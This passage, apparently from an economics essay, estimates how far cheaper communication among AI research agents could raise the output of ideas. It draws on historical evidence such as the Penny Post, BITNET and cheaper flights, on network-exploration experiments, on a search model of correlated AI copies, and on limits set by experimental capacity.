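These results show that models with vast knowledge can now make discoveries, which settles the factual part of Patel's puzzle. They also count against Mi and colleagues' assumption that only human brains can create new ideas. The models of 2025 already had very wide knowledge, so better reasoning and search probably explain more of the change than wider access to knowledge does. Tao's remark about brute force fits this explanation, although newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

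The results don't measure how much recombination contributed, because a proof can be correct whether its ideas come from distant fields or from the same textbook. Finding out would require tracing the source of each step. The results also don't measure the value of communication between AI systems, because nobody has compared these successes with attempts by similar models that shared more or less information. Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI, since a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Weitzman's limit would apply much sooner in fields where each promising combination needs months of laboratory work.

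## What happened when communication became cheaper in the past

The gains from saved time and wider choice come from calculations that could leave out something important. History provides a way to check them. The cost of communication has fallen sharply several times, and economists have measured what scientists and inventors produced afterwards. They look for natural experiments, in which an outside event lowers the cost more, or sooner, for some researchers than for others. They can then use the researchers whose costs fell less or later to estimate roughly what would have happened without the event.

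### Letters for a penny

In the 1830s, British scientists in different towns kept in touch mainly by letter, and postage rose with distance. A single sheet cost 4 pence to send up to 15 miles and 12 pence to send 230 to 300 miles. Sending three sheets from London to Edinburgh cost 39½ pence, which was 10 to 20 percent of a professor's daily wage. In January 1840, the Uniform Penny Post set a price of one penny for any letter of up to half an ounce, whatever the distance. The three sheets then cost 2 pence to send. Within a year, the number of letters posted in Great Britain rose from 73 million to 151 million.

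John Henslow, Charles Darwin's mentor, used the penny post to organise agricultural experiments. He circulated 100 copies of printed instructions, and later wrote that he could never have kept up the resulting correspondence without it.

Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues (2022), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, measured the effect on science using citations in the *Philosophical Transactions*, the leading British scientific journal, from 1830 to 1849. Postage fell most between distant towns, so they checked whether citations between those towns rose most. For each 1 percent that postage fell, citations rose by 0.9 to 1.2 percent. In the 1830s, scientists cited one another much less when postage between them was high, and the reform removed about 70 percent of that difference.

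The estimates of 0.9 and 1.2 percent rest on only 345 and 198 observations, each covering one pair of towns in one decade. They measure only whose work scientists knew about. The method sets aside changes in how much each town published, so it would give the same estimates even if the total number of discoveries had stayed the same.

Patents are closer to a count of new ideas. For each town in England and Wales except London, Hanlon and colleagues calculated how much the reform improved access by letter to other places, giving more weight to large and nearby ones. After adjusting for population and the spread of railways at the time, they report that a town with a one-standard-deviation larger improvement (roughly the gap between an average town and one in the top sixth) produced 2.2 to 3.3 percent more patents.

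That figure is probably too low. It comes from reading the regression coefficients, 0.075 and 0.114, as numbers of patents per town. Hanlon and colleagues ran a Poisson regression, in which coefficients measure proportional changes, so these two imply about 8 and 12 percent more patents. Other ways of calculating access give 31 and 48 percent. The main estimates are imprecise enough that the true effect could be close to zero.

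### Email between universities

BITNET, a computer network that began in 1981, gave American academics email, file transfer and mailing lists on almost 3,000 topics. It connected three universities in its first year and 365 by 1990. Computing centre directors decided when their universities joined, so the timing probably had little to do with how well each university's research was going.

*Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) studied 270 universities and the papers they published in seven leading electrical engineering journals. After both universities in a pair joined BITNET, an early network used for email, collaboration between them rose by about 40 percent on average. Middle-ranked universities gained most, mainly by working more with top-ranked ones nearby. Email therefore seems to have been most useful to people who could also meet. One possible explanation for the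 middle-ranked universities' gains is that researchers at leading universities ran the expensive equipment and sent the data to colleagues elsewhere for analysis.

The seven journals didn't publish more papers as the network grew. The study therefore measures a shift from single-university papers towards joint papers, and can't show whether researchers had more ideas in total.

*ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022) compared patents from universities that had joined BITNET with those from universities that joined later. Joining added 0.3 university patents a year per 100,000 local people, about 34 percent of the average at connected universities. However, many universities had almost no patents, and a method better suited to such data gives an increase of about 11 percent.

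The additional patents may also have been less valuable. Patents from connected universities received about 13 percent fewer citations each. If the number of patents rose by 11 percent, total citations would therefore have fallen by about 3 percent. A direct estimate shows total citations rising, but it uses the same method that produced the 34 percent figure.

Several details suggest that communication caused the increase in patents. Most of the extra patents came from teams with at least one new member, and they cited inventors near other connected universities more often. The effect at universities in sparsely populated areas, where researchers had fewer colleagues nearby, was more than ten times the effect at urban ones. Wernsdorf and colleagues found no clear effect on company inventors, who had no access to the network, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out.

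BITNET's effect can't be expressed per percentage fall in cost, because email replaced a mixture of letters, phone calls and trips, which had no single price to compare with the 11 percent.

### More citations, but fewer between fields

The US National Science Foundation created a faster network, NSFnet, in 1985 to link five supercomputing centres. Universities soon joined and used it mostly to send email and files. *Communication Costs in Science* (Goldstein, 2020) followed 108 leading research institutions across 20 fields from 1981 to 1999. After an institution joined, its papers received about 10 percent more citations each. The estimated increase falls to 4 percent if the analysis allows each institution its own long-run trend. The number of papers did not rise, and neither did collaboration between connected institutions.

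The timing makes these results less certain. Of the 108 institutions, 89 joined in 1986 or 1987, and the effect took two or three years to appear. By then, very few unconnected institutions were left for comparison. More citations could also mean that a paper was easier to find, even if it was no better.

The evidence from NSFnet is the most relevant to recombination. When two institutions were both connected to the network, researchers at one became 8 percent more likely to cite the other's work in their own field, but 3 percent less likely to cite its work in a different field. Goldstein attributes this to limits on how much people can read. Someone who suddenly has access to far more papers has to filter them, and may keep those closest to their own interests.

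This is evidence that people don't necessarily use everything that becomes available to them. If researchers had 100 times as many pairs of ideas available but filtered them in this way, they would mostly explore pairs within their own fields. AI systems can read more, so they may filter less narrowly, but they still have to choose because their context windows are limited.

### Cheaper flights and distant colleagues

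Researchers also communicate by visiting one another. Between 1994 and 2011, the low-cost airline Southwest began flying many new American routes, and fares on those routes fell by 17 to 19 percent. In *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* (2020), Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé examined 758 pairs of chemists who worked near opposite ends of such routes. The number of papers these pairs wrote together rose by about 66 percent, with a plausible range of 30 to 110 percent. Among mathematicians, who rarely need to share equipment, the rise was about 28 percent.

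The number of joint papers did not start to rise before the flights began. When Catalini and colleagues assigned random starting dates to the routes, the effect disappeared, as expected if cheaper travel was the cause. They also found more novel and higher-quality joint projects after the fares fell.

The large percentage comes from a small base. These pairs of chemists averaged only 0.11 joint papers a year, and most wrote just one in the whole period. The main sample includes only pairs who collaborated at some point, though adding a random set of pairs who never did gives similar results. A chemist who started working with a distant colleague may also have written fewer papers with nearby ones, which a count of papers by distant pairs would not show.

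Remote collaboration may produce a different kind of research. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, analysed 20 million papers and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century. Teams spread across cities were less likely to make breakthroughs than teams in one place, across all fields, periods and team sizes. Members of remote teams tended to work together on technical tasks, such as analysing data, and were less likely to work together on coming up with ideas or designing the research.

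This is a correlation, and people may choose remote colleagues for technical jobs in particular. But it fits the evidence from BITNET and cheap flights that messages work best alongside meetings. If early, half-formed ideas are hard to put into writing, cheaper messages would help little with the most original part of research. Sharing an AI agent's full log might preserve more of that early thinking, if the agent wrote it down.

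### When the exchange stopped

Unlike these reforms, the First World War made communication harder. After 1914, scientists in Britain, France and their allies lost contact with those in Germany and Austria-Hungary. Foreign journals arrived very late, international conferences stopped, and Allied scientists continued to boycott their former enemies after the war. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) found that the share of citations going to recent research from the other side fell by about 85 percent, relative to research from home.

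Scientists were more likely unaware of their enemies' new results than refusing to cite them for political reasons. If they had been refusing, they would also have stopped citing the other side's older work, but citations to pre-war research did not fall disproportionately.

Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by comparing fields that had relied on the other side's best research with fields that had relied on research from home. American biochemists had relied on foreign work, while American biologists had relied mostly on American work. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers in leading journals fell by about 30 percent compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on foreign research also produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

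The main difficulty is separating the effect of lost knowledge from the other disruptions of war. Comparing two groups of scientists in the same country removes the effect of any disruption that affected both equally. The results also hold after allowing for separate changes in each field on each side, and after excluding chemists, many of whom worked on weapons.

After a 30 percent fall, restoring access would multiply output by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. That figure applies to a field that has lost most contact with its main source of new results, and most researchers today are not in that position. Iaria and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to access is now working out which of the millions of papers published each year are at the frontier.

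Access to the very best work mattered most. Scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of foreign papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 percent. In absolute terms, scientists with above-average output lost 5 to 15 times as much as the rest. So an AI system that shares everything equally may add little beyond one that reliably passes on the few most important results.

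### What firms already gain from one another

Natural experiments measure the effect of easier sharing, while estimates of knowledge spillovers measure how much value already passes between firms. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) used data on US firms to separate the help a firm's research gives to others working on similar technologies from the sales it takes from competitors. They estimated that an extra dollar of research earned a return of about 21 percent for the firm that spent it and about 55 percent for society.

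This gap measures the return on extra research spending, with no change in communication, so it can't be used to estimate m. It shows that much of the benefit of research already reaches other firms. Suppose that easier sharing raised the part going to others by half, from 34 points to 51, and left the firm's own return unchanged. The total return would rise from 55 to 72 percent, so the same research would be worth about 1.3 times as much.

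An update by Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, estimated the return on R&D at about 14 percent for the firm and 58 percent for society. Spillovers rose temporarily around the dot-com boom, but at the end of the period they were about as large as in the mid-1980s. Email and the web made communication between firms far cheaper over those three decades. If the cost of communication had been the main limit on spillovers, they should have grown and stayed larger, though other changes, such as greater secrecy, could have hidden such an increase.

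### Turning an effect into an elasticity

These studies involve cost changes of very different sizes, so their effects are hard to compare directly. An elasticity puts them on the same scale. It is the percentage rise in output for each 1 percent fall in cost. For large changes, the calculation uses logarithms:

elasticity = ln(output after / output before) / ln(cost before / cost after)

In the study of cheaper flights, Southwest's arrival lowered the logarithm of fares by 0.191 and raised the logarithm of chemists' joint papers by 0.505. The elasticity is 0.505/0.191, or about 2.6, which means joint papers rose by roughly 2.6% for each 1% drop in fares.

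The Penny Post allows a rough calculation for patents as a whole. Patents per town outside London rose 80 percent, from 3.43 in the 1830s to 6.16 in the 1840s. In the English and Welsh part of the citation data, a letter between two towns had typically cost about 12 pence. If the fall to one penny caused the whole increase in patents, the elasticity was about 0.24. But population also grew, and Hanlon and colleagues' estimates suggest this explains about a third of the increase. Removing that third leaves an elasticity of about 0.16. Even this may be too high, because railways spread during the 1840s and court rulings had made patents more attractive.

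The table also includes the model that Akcigit and colleagues fitted to patent data, in which US inventors interact as much as German ones.

| Change | Outcome | Fall in cost | Rise in outcome | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper flights | Joint papers by pairs of chemists | 17% | 66% | 2.6 |
| Cheaper flights | Joint papers by pairs of mathematicians | 17% (assumed the same) | 28% | 1.3 |
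| Penny Post | Citations between towns | Varies by pair | Varies by pair | 0.9–1.2 |
| Easier interaction between inventors | Economic growth, in a fitted model | 22% | 17% | 0.6 |
| Penny Post | All patents outside London | 91% | 80% | 0.24, or 0.16 after allowing for population |

The elasticity is much lower for total patents than for collaboration between particular people. That makes sense because two chemists can write more papers together by writing fewer with others. Switching collaborators in this way doesn't increase a country's total number of patents, so the elasticity for total patents is the better guide for estimating m.

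### Extrapolating to a 1,000-fold fall

If the elasticity stays constant, a k-fold fall in the cost of communication multiplies output by k to the power of the elasticity. The table shows the results for a range of values.

| Elasticity | Cost falls 2-fold | Cost falls 10-fold | Cost falls 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.07 | 1.26 | 2.0 |
| 0.16 | 1.12 | 1.45 | 3.0 |
| 0.24 | 1.18 | 1.74 | 5.2 |
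| 0.30 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 7.9 |

If the cost of communication halves, it barely matters whether the elasticity is 0.1 or 0.3. If the cost falls 1,000-fold, an elasticity of 0.1 gives twice as many ideas, while 0.3 gives eight times as many. With the chemists' elasticity of 2.6, the same formula gives tens of millions of times as many joint papers, which is absurd. Fares in that study fell by less than a fifth, so it provides no information about what happens when travel is almost free.

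Such a prediction would have been far too high for the Penny Post. Hanlon and colleagues studied letters sent to London during one week of 1838, comparing towns just on either side of the distances at which the postage rate stepped up. Their preferred estimate was that each 1 percent rise in postage reduced the number of letters by about 1.5 percent. If that relationship held for large price cuts, reducing postage from 8 pence to one penny would have produced about 23 times as many of the letters that had cost 8 pence. By 1849, the total number of letters in Great Britain was about four times its 1839 level.

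Part of the error may come from the small sample of 98 towns. But the estimate also reflects people's choice of where to send letters. Someone who faced a high rate to London could write to Bristol instead, so the number of letters to London depended strongly on the price of sending them. When all letters became cheap at once, people no longer had a more expensive destination to switch from.

Comparing connected and unconnected researchers can also misstate how much email or a similar network raises total output. Suppose that two universities each publish 100 papers a year in journals with a fixed number of pages. One gets email and publishes 105, while the other drops to 95. The comparison shows an advantage of about 11 percent, although the total hasn't changed. If the connected university's discoveries instead help the other one publish more too, the comparison misses part of the gain.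 Early members of a network also have few people to write to, so their experience may understate what happens once everyone has joined.

Measuring output by citations adds another source of error. With an elasticity of 0.9 to 1.2, a 1,000-fold fall in cost would mean roughly 500 to 4,000 times as many citations, but this would not imply a similar increase in ideas. NSFnet raised citations per paper but not the number of papers.

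### Which cost fell

An elasticity also depends on which costs it includes. The Penny Post cut the price of sending a letter, but scientists still had to write and read it. Suppose that postage for three sheets from London to Edinburgh was 15 percent of a day's wage, and that writing and reading them took time worth another 20 percent. The reform cut postage about 20-fold, but the full cost fell only from 35 to about 21 percent of a day's wage, a factor of 1.7. If the scientists then had twice as many ideas, the elasticity would be 0.23 with respect to postage and 1.3 with respect to the full cost.

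AI systems could reduce the effort of writing and reading messages as well as the price of sending them. An elasticity based on postage alone may therefore underestimate the effect of reducing both by the same factor. But an elasticity of 1.3 would predict about 8,000 times as many ideas if both fell 1,000-fold, which is no more believable than the prediction for chemists.

The elasticity should shrink as communication becomes cheaper, because communication then makes up less of the cost of research. For example, if researchers spend 40 percent of their time communicating, the earlier formula for saved time implies that cutting that time by 10 percent raises output by about 4 percent, an elasticity of 0.39. Extrapolating that elasticity to a 1,000-fold cut would multiply output by about 15, but the formula gives a multiple of only 1.67.

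There is also some historical evidence that the benefits of cheaper communication level off. Wernsdorf and colleagues cite a study that found no effect of basic internet access on the productivity of inventors in firms. They think BITNET had a larger effect because it arrived earlier, when communication costs had more room to fall.

The range of 2 to 8 assumes a constant elasticity, so the true value may lie outside it. The Penny Post cut prices about 12-fold, by far the largest fall among the studies that measured a price. A 1,000-fold fall equals nearly three such reforms in a row, and the second and third would probably achieve less than the first.

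### Why the gains can't be multiplied together

When a historical study finds that cheaper communication led to more ideas, its figure combines several kinds of gain. Email, for example, let scientists spend less time writing and posting letters, hear about results sooner, come across ideas that would otherwise never have reached them, and find new people to work with.

An m of 3 taken from the Penny Post, using the elasticity of 0.16, already includes the gains from saved time (1.67) and a wider choice of ideas (1.3). Multiplying the 3 by both gains would give 6.5, but this would count them twice. The valid comparison is between the 3 and the product of the two gains, which is about 2.2.

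Cheap postage may also have persuaded more people to take up inventing. If so, some of the extra patents came from greater research effort, R, rather than higher research productivity. The comparison between two communities of 1,000 holds effort fixed, so an analyst would need to remove the effect of added effort from the historical figure before using it as m.

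## How shared knowledge affects duplication and variety

The estimate of the gain from wider choice assumed that researchers who can all use the same ideas will still test different ones. In that example, 100 specialists each tested 50 pairs of ideas a year, and together the fully connected group tested the best 5,000. If instead every specialist ranks the pairs in the same order and starts from the top, the group tests only the top 50 pairs, 100 times each. With perfect judgement and a thin tail, those 50 pairs are worth less than 2 percent as much as the best 5,000, and less than 3 percent as much as the pairs the specialists would have tested without communicating.

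Sharing can also reduce duplication, which is effort spent on something another researcher has done or is doing. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, point to hundreds of cases in which several people made the same discovery at about the same time. Examples include natural selection (Darwin and Wallace), calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and oxygen (Scheele, Priestley and Lavoisier). Muthukrishna and Henrich add a case from their own field, in which two teams published similar experiments online on the same day.

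Their explanation is that people who know the same existing ideas tend to reach the same new ones. If so, the effect of sharing depends on what researchers share. Reading the same results makes them more likely to think alike, while seeing one another's plans and failed attempts lets them avoid duplicating work.

### The case for larger, better-connected populations

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, technology therefore improves faster in a larger population. For most of history, better technology mainly allowed more people to survive, so population should also have grown faster the larger it was. Kremer found this pattern in estimates of world population going back a million years. He also compared regions that lost contact when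 the seas rose at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa together had the most people and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania.

In the idea production function, this is mostly evidence about research effort, R, because a larger population contains more inventors. An anthropological model that Joseph Henrich published in 2004 says more about communication. As Muthukrishna and Henrich explain it, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person they can observe. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck or insight, and the best of them becomes the person whom the next generation copies. With the distribution that Henrich chose, the top skill changes in each generation by

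β(ln N + 0.577) − α

where N is the number of learners in contact with one another, α is how far a typical learner falls short, and β is how widely the results vary. Skill improves only if N is above a threshold, e^(α/β − 0.577).

If α is seven times β, the threshold is about 616 people. Two isolated villages of 400 would each lose skill in every generation, but they would gain skill if they merged into one group of 800 learners. If better teaching halved α, the threshold would drop to 19 people, and each village could gain skill without merging.

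AI agents that keep full logs lose little when they pass on knowledge, so even a small team should be able to keep what it has learned. However, Henrich's model can't show how fast they would improve, because all improvement in the model comes from variation in copying, and perfect copying would leave skill unchanged.

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Kline and Boyd tested the prediction with the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted the tools and scored their complexity by the number of working parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1, and a baited crab trap scored 16. Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool. Hawaii had 250 times as many people (275,000) but only about 5.5 times as many kinds of tool (71). Hawaii had little contact with other island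 groups, so its large toolkit is better evidence for the effect of population size than of communication. Across the islands, however, those with more contact tended to have more tools, according to Muthukrishna and Henrich.

### Objections to the population evidence

An earlier study of hunter-gatherers from several continents, however, found no effect of population size. Kline and Boyd object that it left out contact between neighbouring groups, which is easier to measure on islands. Collard and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that larger populations of farmers and herders had more tools, with more parts. But they note that Kline and Boyd's sample was half the size of the earlier study's and came from a single region.

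*Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (Read, 2012) argues that the data from Tasmania and Oceania don't support Henrich's model at all. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen et al., 2016) objects that such models link population to technology only under implausible conditions, and that their predictions conflict with the archaeological record. Tasmania was Henrich's main example of a population that lost technology after it became isolated. A review cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay et al., 2019) found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but made more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes.

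Causation may also run in both directions. Kremer assumes that better technology supports more people, so good fishing tools could be the reason an island has a large population.

Experiments avoid this problem by controlling how many people each participant can learn from. Muthukrishna and Henrich describe three sets of experiments in which skill at complex tasks built up over successive generations of participants when each could learn from more people. But in an experiment with paper planes by Fay and colleagues, participants who could study one earlier plane improved over the generations, while those who could study two or four did not, although they had access to better planes. The extra planes may have overloaded their memory.

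This evidence suggests that contact helps small groups learn difficult skills, but it gives no usable figure for m. Muthukrishna and Henrich accept that too much contact reduces variety, but they think human societies will probably keep gaining from more contact because real social networks are still very sparse. That reason doesn't apply to AI copies that read everything the others write.

### When full connection makes groups worse

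*The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (David Lazer and Allan Friedman, 2007) is the best-known case for slower communication. It describes a simulation in which 100 agents looked for the best combination of 20 yes-or-no choices, where the value of each choice depended on several others. An agent copied its best-performing contact if that contact had a better solution, and otherwise tried changing one of its own choices. Fully connected agents improved fastest at first, but then all settled on the same decent solution, which no single change could improve. Agents with only a few contacts improved more slowly but ended up with better solutions.

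*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) found the reverse with people. Groups did better when information could travel through them faster. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 searched a two-dimensional map for the most rewarding spot, with many lower peaks that could mislead them. Each person could see the results of three others, and the experimenters varied how quickly information could travel through the whole group.

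*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) used a task closer to cumulative research. Groups of six people had 72 trials each to develop a virtual remedy by mixing ingredients three at a time. Two of the 56 possible starting mixtures unlocked a new ingredient, and each began a separate path of discoveries, A or B. To get beyond the third level, a player had to combine the third ingredient from path A with the third from path B.

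In fully connected groups, each person saw everyone else's remedies after every trial. Partially connected groups were split into three pairs, and people occasionally visited other pairs in the second half of the experiment. The table shows how many groups found each of the two key ingredients.

| Groups that found | Fully connected | Partially connected |
|---|---|---|
| The third ingredient on path A | 50% | 92% |
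| The third ingredient on path B | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 0% | 58% |

Players usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. This put fully connected groups ahead early on, but they soon committed to one path, and switching to the other would have lowered their scores for a while. On average, they found their best remedy after only 35 trials.

Separation helps only if the separate teams choose different paths. In three of the 12 partially connected groups, all three pairs took the same path and had nothing to combine. We would expect the same proportion, a quarter, if each pair had chosen by tossing a coin. With ten separate teams choosing this way, the chance of all taking the same path would be only 0.2 percent. Copies of an AI model are less independent, because a bias toward path A in the model would affect every team.

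### Which features of a task matter

Derex and Boyd say their result differed from Mason and Watts's because the tasks differed. On the map, a player stuck on a low peak could jump anywhere at any time, so early agreement did little lasting harm. In the remedy task, players could reach the best solutions only by first completing both paths.

How well a group does also depends on whether its members pass on finished solutions or help one another find new ones. In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) simulated groups of 16 agents with different skills. An agent could either copy its best contact or ask its contacts which next step their own skills suggested. When agents only copied, a group arranged in a line, with each agent in contact with its neighbours, did better than a fully connected group. The fully connected group found worse solutions than agents working alone.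 When agents only asked for suggestions, the fully connected group did better than the line, but weaker members were left behind because good solutions didn't spread. Akçakır and colleagues recommend collaborating first and copying later.

Other studies also find that the effect depends on the problem and on how people learn. *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008) found that the best network depended on how much exploration the problem needed. In the simulations in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016), faster networks did better when agents copied the most common solution, and slower ones did better when agents copied the best performer. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) studied 16-person networks and found that dense clusters of contacts led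 people to gather more varied facts but propose less varied theories. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) used data science competitions, which resemble the work AI agents already do, and found that groups with slower communication reached better solutions in every trial.

| Feature | Favours full connection | Favours some separation |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching better solutions | Members can try any solution at any time | Early choices determine what members can try later |
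| Misleading solutions | Few decent solutions that are hard to improve | Many |
| What members share | Evidence, skills and suggestions | Finished solutions that others copy |
| Time available | Short | Long |
| Risk of losing knowledge | High in small groups | Low, for example because members keep full records |

Much frontier research has at least the first two features in the right-hand column. Separation may also have fewer drawbacks for AI systems than for people. Derex and Boyd warn that, outside the laboratory, small isolated groups forget things and invent more slowly. AI teams with full logs needn't forget anything, and they can merge their records whenever they choose. A laboratory with 1,000 agents could therefore run ten separate teams for a week and then let every team read the others' work.

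### Better information, worse search

Groups can share information without losing variety. Nakajima (2026) demonstrates this in *The Shared Discovery Paradox* with a search problem small enough to calculate exactly. One of 16 boxes contains a prize, and eight searchers can open one box each. The group succeeds if anyone finds the prize. Each searcher gets a private clue that names the right box with probability 0.20 and each wrong box with probability 0.053.

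If all the searchers follow their own clues, the group fails only when all eight clues are wrong, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8^8, or 83.2 percent. If they instead pool their clues and all open the box that the most clues name, the group succeeds 38.3 percent of the time. Each searcher is then almost twice as likely to be right as with a single clue, but the group opens only one box. Eight searchers who ignored the clues and opened eight different boxes would succeed half the time.

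The best plan is to pool the clues, rank the boxes, and send one searcher to each of the top eight. This succeeds 85.9 percent of the time. Even seven searchers using this plan have a slightly better chance than eight who follow their own clues.

If one of the eight searchers follows the group's best guess instead of their own clue, the chance of success falls from 83.2 to 79.1 percent, and it falls further with each additional searcher who switches. The group's best guess is the box named by the most clues, so at least one searcher is always opening it already. A searcher who switches to it adds nothing and may leave another box unopened.

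Rewards can spread the searchers out without a coordinator. If they see the pooled clues and those who find the prize split it equally, each searcher has a reason to avoid crowded boxes. When they all use the same strategy, the group succeeds 59.9 percent of the time, which is better than following one guess but worse than using private clues. A stricter rule pays the prize only if exactly one searcher finds it. If the searchers then settle into fixed choices that none wants to change, each opens a different one of the top eight boxes. For AI agents, assigning the boxes directly is probably simpler.

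Nakajima notes that following the pooled guess works well when there are enough clues to identify the right box. The example also gives each searcher only one attempt. If a group followed one guess at a time, recorded each failure and moved on, it would open in eight rounds the same eight boxes that the coordinated group opened in one. Convergence mainly slows a search like this, but in the remedy task it prevented fully connected groups from ever reaching the best solutions.

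### Why this matters more for copies of one model

Private clues work well in this example because they differ. Copies of one AI model have the same training, so they tend to have the same hunches. Nakajima models this similarity by having each searcher repeat a common clue with probability c and otherwise draw an independent one. The common clue is no more accurate than the others. The table shows the group's chance of success as c rises. The last column is the chance of success when searchers are assigned different boxes, divided by the chance when they follow separate clues.

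| c | Each follows their own clue | All follow the pooled guess | Pool the clues, open different boxes | Gain from pooling and assigning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.2% | 38.3% | 85.9% | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 65.5% | 27.1% | 76.8% | 1.17 |
| 0.9 | 31.9% | 20.6% | 62.1% | 1.95 |
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 57.3% | 2.87 |

Pooling and assigning almost doubles the chance of success when clues are nearly identical, but adds only 3 percent when they are independent, because the searchers then already spread out by themselves. Copies of one model can therefore gain much more from coordination than a varied group of people can. The copies still do worse overall, since even perfect assignment succeeds only 62.1 percent of the time when c is 0.9, compared with 85.9 percent when the clues are independent. This loss is not part of m, because the two communities of 1,000 have equally varied training. A forecast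 of the output of real AI copies would need to subtract it separately.

Monosov (2026), in *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems*, similarly concludes that adding more agents with the same goal, evidence and starting point can produce many lines of inquiry that end in the same place. Monosov argues that discovery by a group of agents requires a division of labour, a shared record that all of them can inspect, and results that others can reuse. Nakajima suggests giving agents different roles and different sources to read. Adding agents that explore at random isn't enough. In the version with independent clues, replacing searchers who follow clues with ones who ignore them lowers the group's chance of success.

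### How many independent opinions 1,000 copies provide

Similarity has a different effect when a group averages its judgements, for example to decide which of several projects looks most promising. Suppose each of n members makes an error with variance σ², and the correlation between any two members' errors is ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² (1 + (n−1)ρ) / n

For independent members, it would be σ² divided by their number. The group's average is therefore as accurate as that of

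n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent members. With ρ = 0.1, 1,000 members count as about 10. Adding more barely helps, since the number can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.01, they count as about 91, and with ρ = 0.5, as only 2.

A search succeeds if a single attempt works, while an average improves when errors cancel out. So even if 1,000 similar copies improve an average only as much as 10 independent researchers would, they may search better than those 10. How well they search depends on how the copies resemble one another as well as on how strongly their successes are correlated.

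In Nakajima's model, each searcher repeats a common clue with probability c and otherwise has their own. The correlation between two searchers' successes is c², so a correlation of 0.1 means that c is about 0.32. Among 1,000 searchers, about 316 would then repeat the common clue and 684 would have their own, giving about 685 independent clues in total.

Shared blind spots are much worse. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of problem, and each copy has a 20 percent chance of solving any problem of the first kind and no chance of solving any of the second. The correlation between two copies' successes is 0.11, almost the same as before. A thousand copies would solve nearly every problem of the first kind and none of the second, so about half of all problems. Seven independent researchers with the same average success rate, 10 percent, would do slightly better. Assigning the copies different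 approaches would help only if one of those approaches could solve problems of the second kind.

The formula is therefore suitable for estimating how well a group of copies can judge ideas together. For search, it supports only the general point that similar members add less than you would expect from their number.

### Setting a correction for overlap

An estimate of m needs a correction for the way sharing changes overlap between researchers. The correction is above one if sharing removes more duplication than it creates, and below one if it draws researchers towards the same work. If d is the share of research effort that needlessly repeats other work, a first estimate is

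(1 − d with easy sharing) / (1 − d today)

Suppose that 20 percent of effort today is needless repetition. If a shared record of plans and failures cut this to 5 percent, the correction would be 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. If everyone instead pursued the same promising leads and repetition rose to 40 percent, the correction would be 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. These shares are assumptions for illustration. Repeating an experiment to check the result doesn't count towards d, because the group learns something from it.

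A correction above one is probably too high, because researchers who stop duplicating work move on to their next-best ideas. In the version of the box search with independent clues, searchers who follow their own clues open an average of 6.16 different boxes, so about 23 percent of their effort is repetition. Assigning them eight different boxes raises the number opened by 30 percent but the chance of success by only 3 percent, because no clue pointed to the extra boxes.

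Similarly, a correction below one can be too low because the leads that many pursue are often better than average. But it can be too high if early agreement permanently ends exploration of a path, as in the remedy task.

A reasonable range for the correction is 0.75 to 1.2, with 1 as the default when nothing is known about how the group divides its work. The upper half of the range suits groups that share plans as well as results and assign members different directions, while the lower half suits groups whose members all see the same ranking and choose for themselves. If nearly everyone pursues the same best guess, even 0.75 is too high. For AI agents, an analyst can replace these assumptions with a count of the different approaches in real teams' logs.

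How the correction applies depends on the rest of the estimate:

- The earlier gain of 1.3 from wider choice assumes that nobody tests the same pair twice, so it needs the correction.
- The ratios in Nakajima's example already include the benefit of better information. Multiplying one of them by the gain from wider choice would count that benefit twice.
- Historical estimates, such as the m of 3 from the Penny Post, already reflect how cheaper communication changed overlap among people. They need a further correction only if AI systems would converge more, or coordinate better, than people did.
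- If an analyst has already raised λ to allow for less duplication, applying a correction above one as well would count the same gain twice.

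## What limits innovation once sharing is cheap

The estimate that saved time could raise output by a factor of 1.67 assumed that the saved hours would be as productive as existing ones. However, the two communities of 1,000 have the same laboratories and computers, so the one where sharing is easier has more time to think but no more capacity to experiment.

### A cap on the gain

Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 0, thinking can't replace experiments at all, and whichever is scarcer sets the pace. If it is below 1, extra thinking helps only up to a limit. Suppose that the two have equal weight, that the elasticity is 0.5, and that cheaper sharing makes thinking m times as productive. With the same stock of experiments, the output of ideas then rises by a factor of

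1 / (0.5/m + 0.5)

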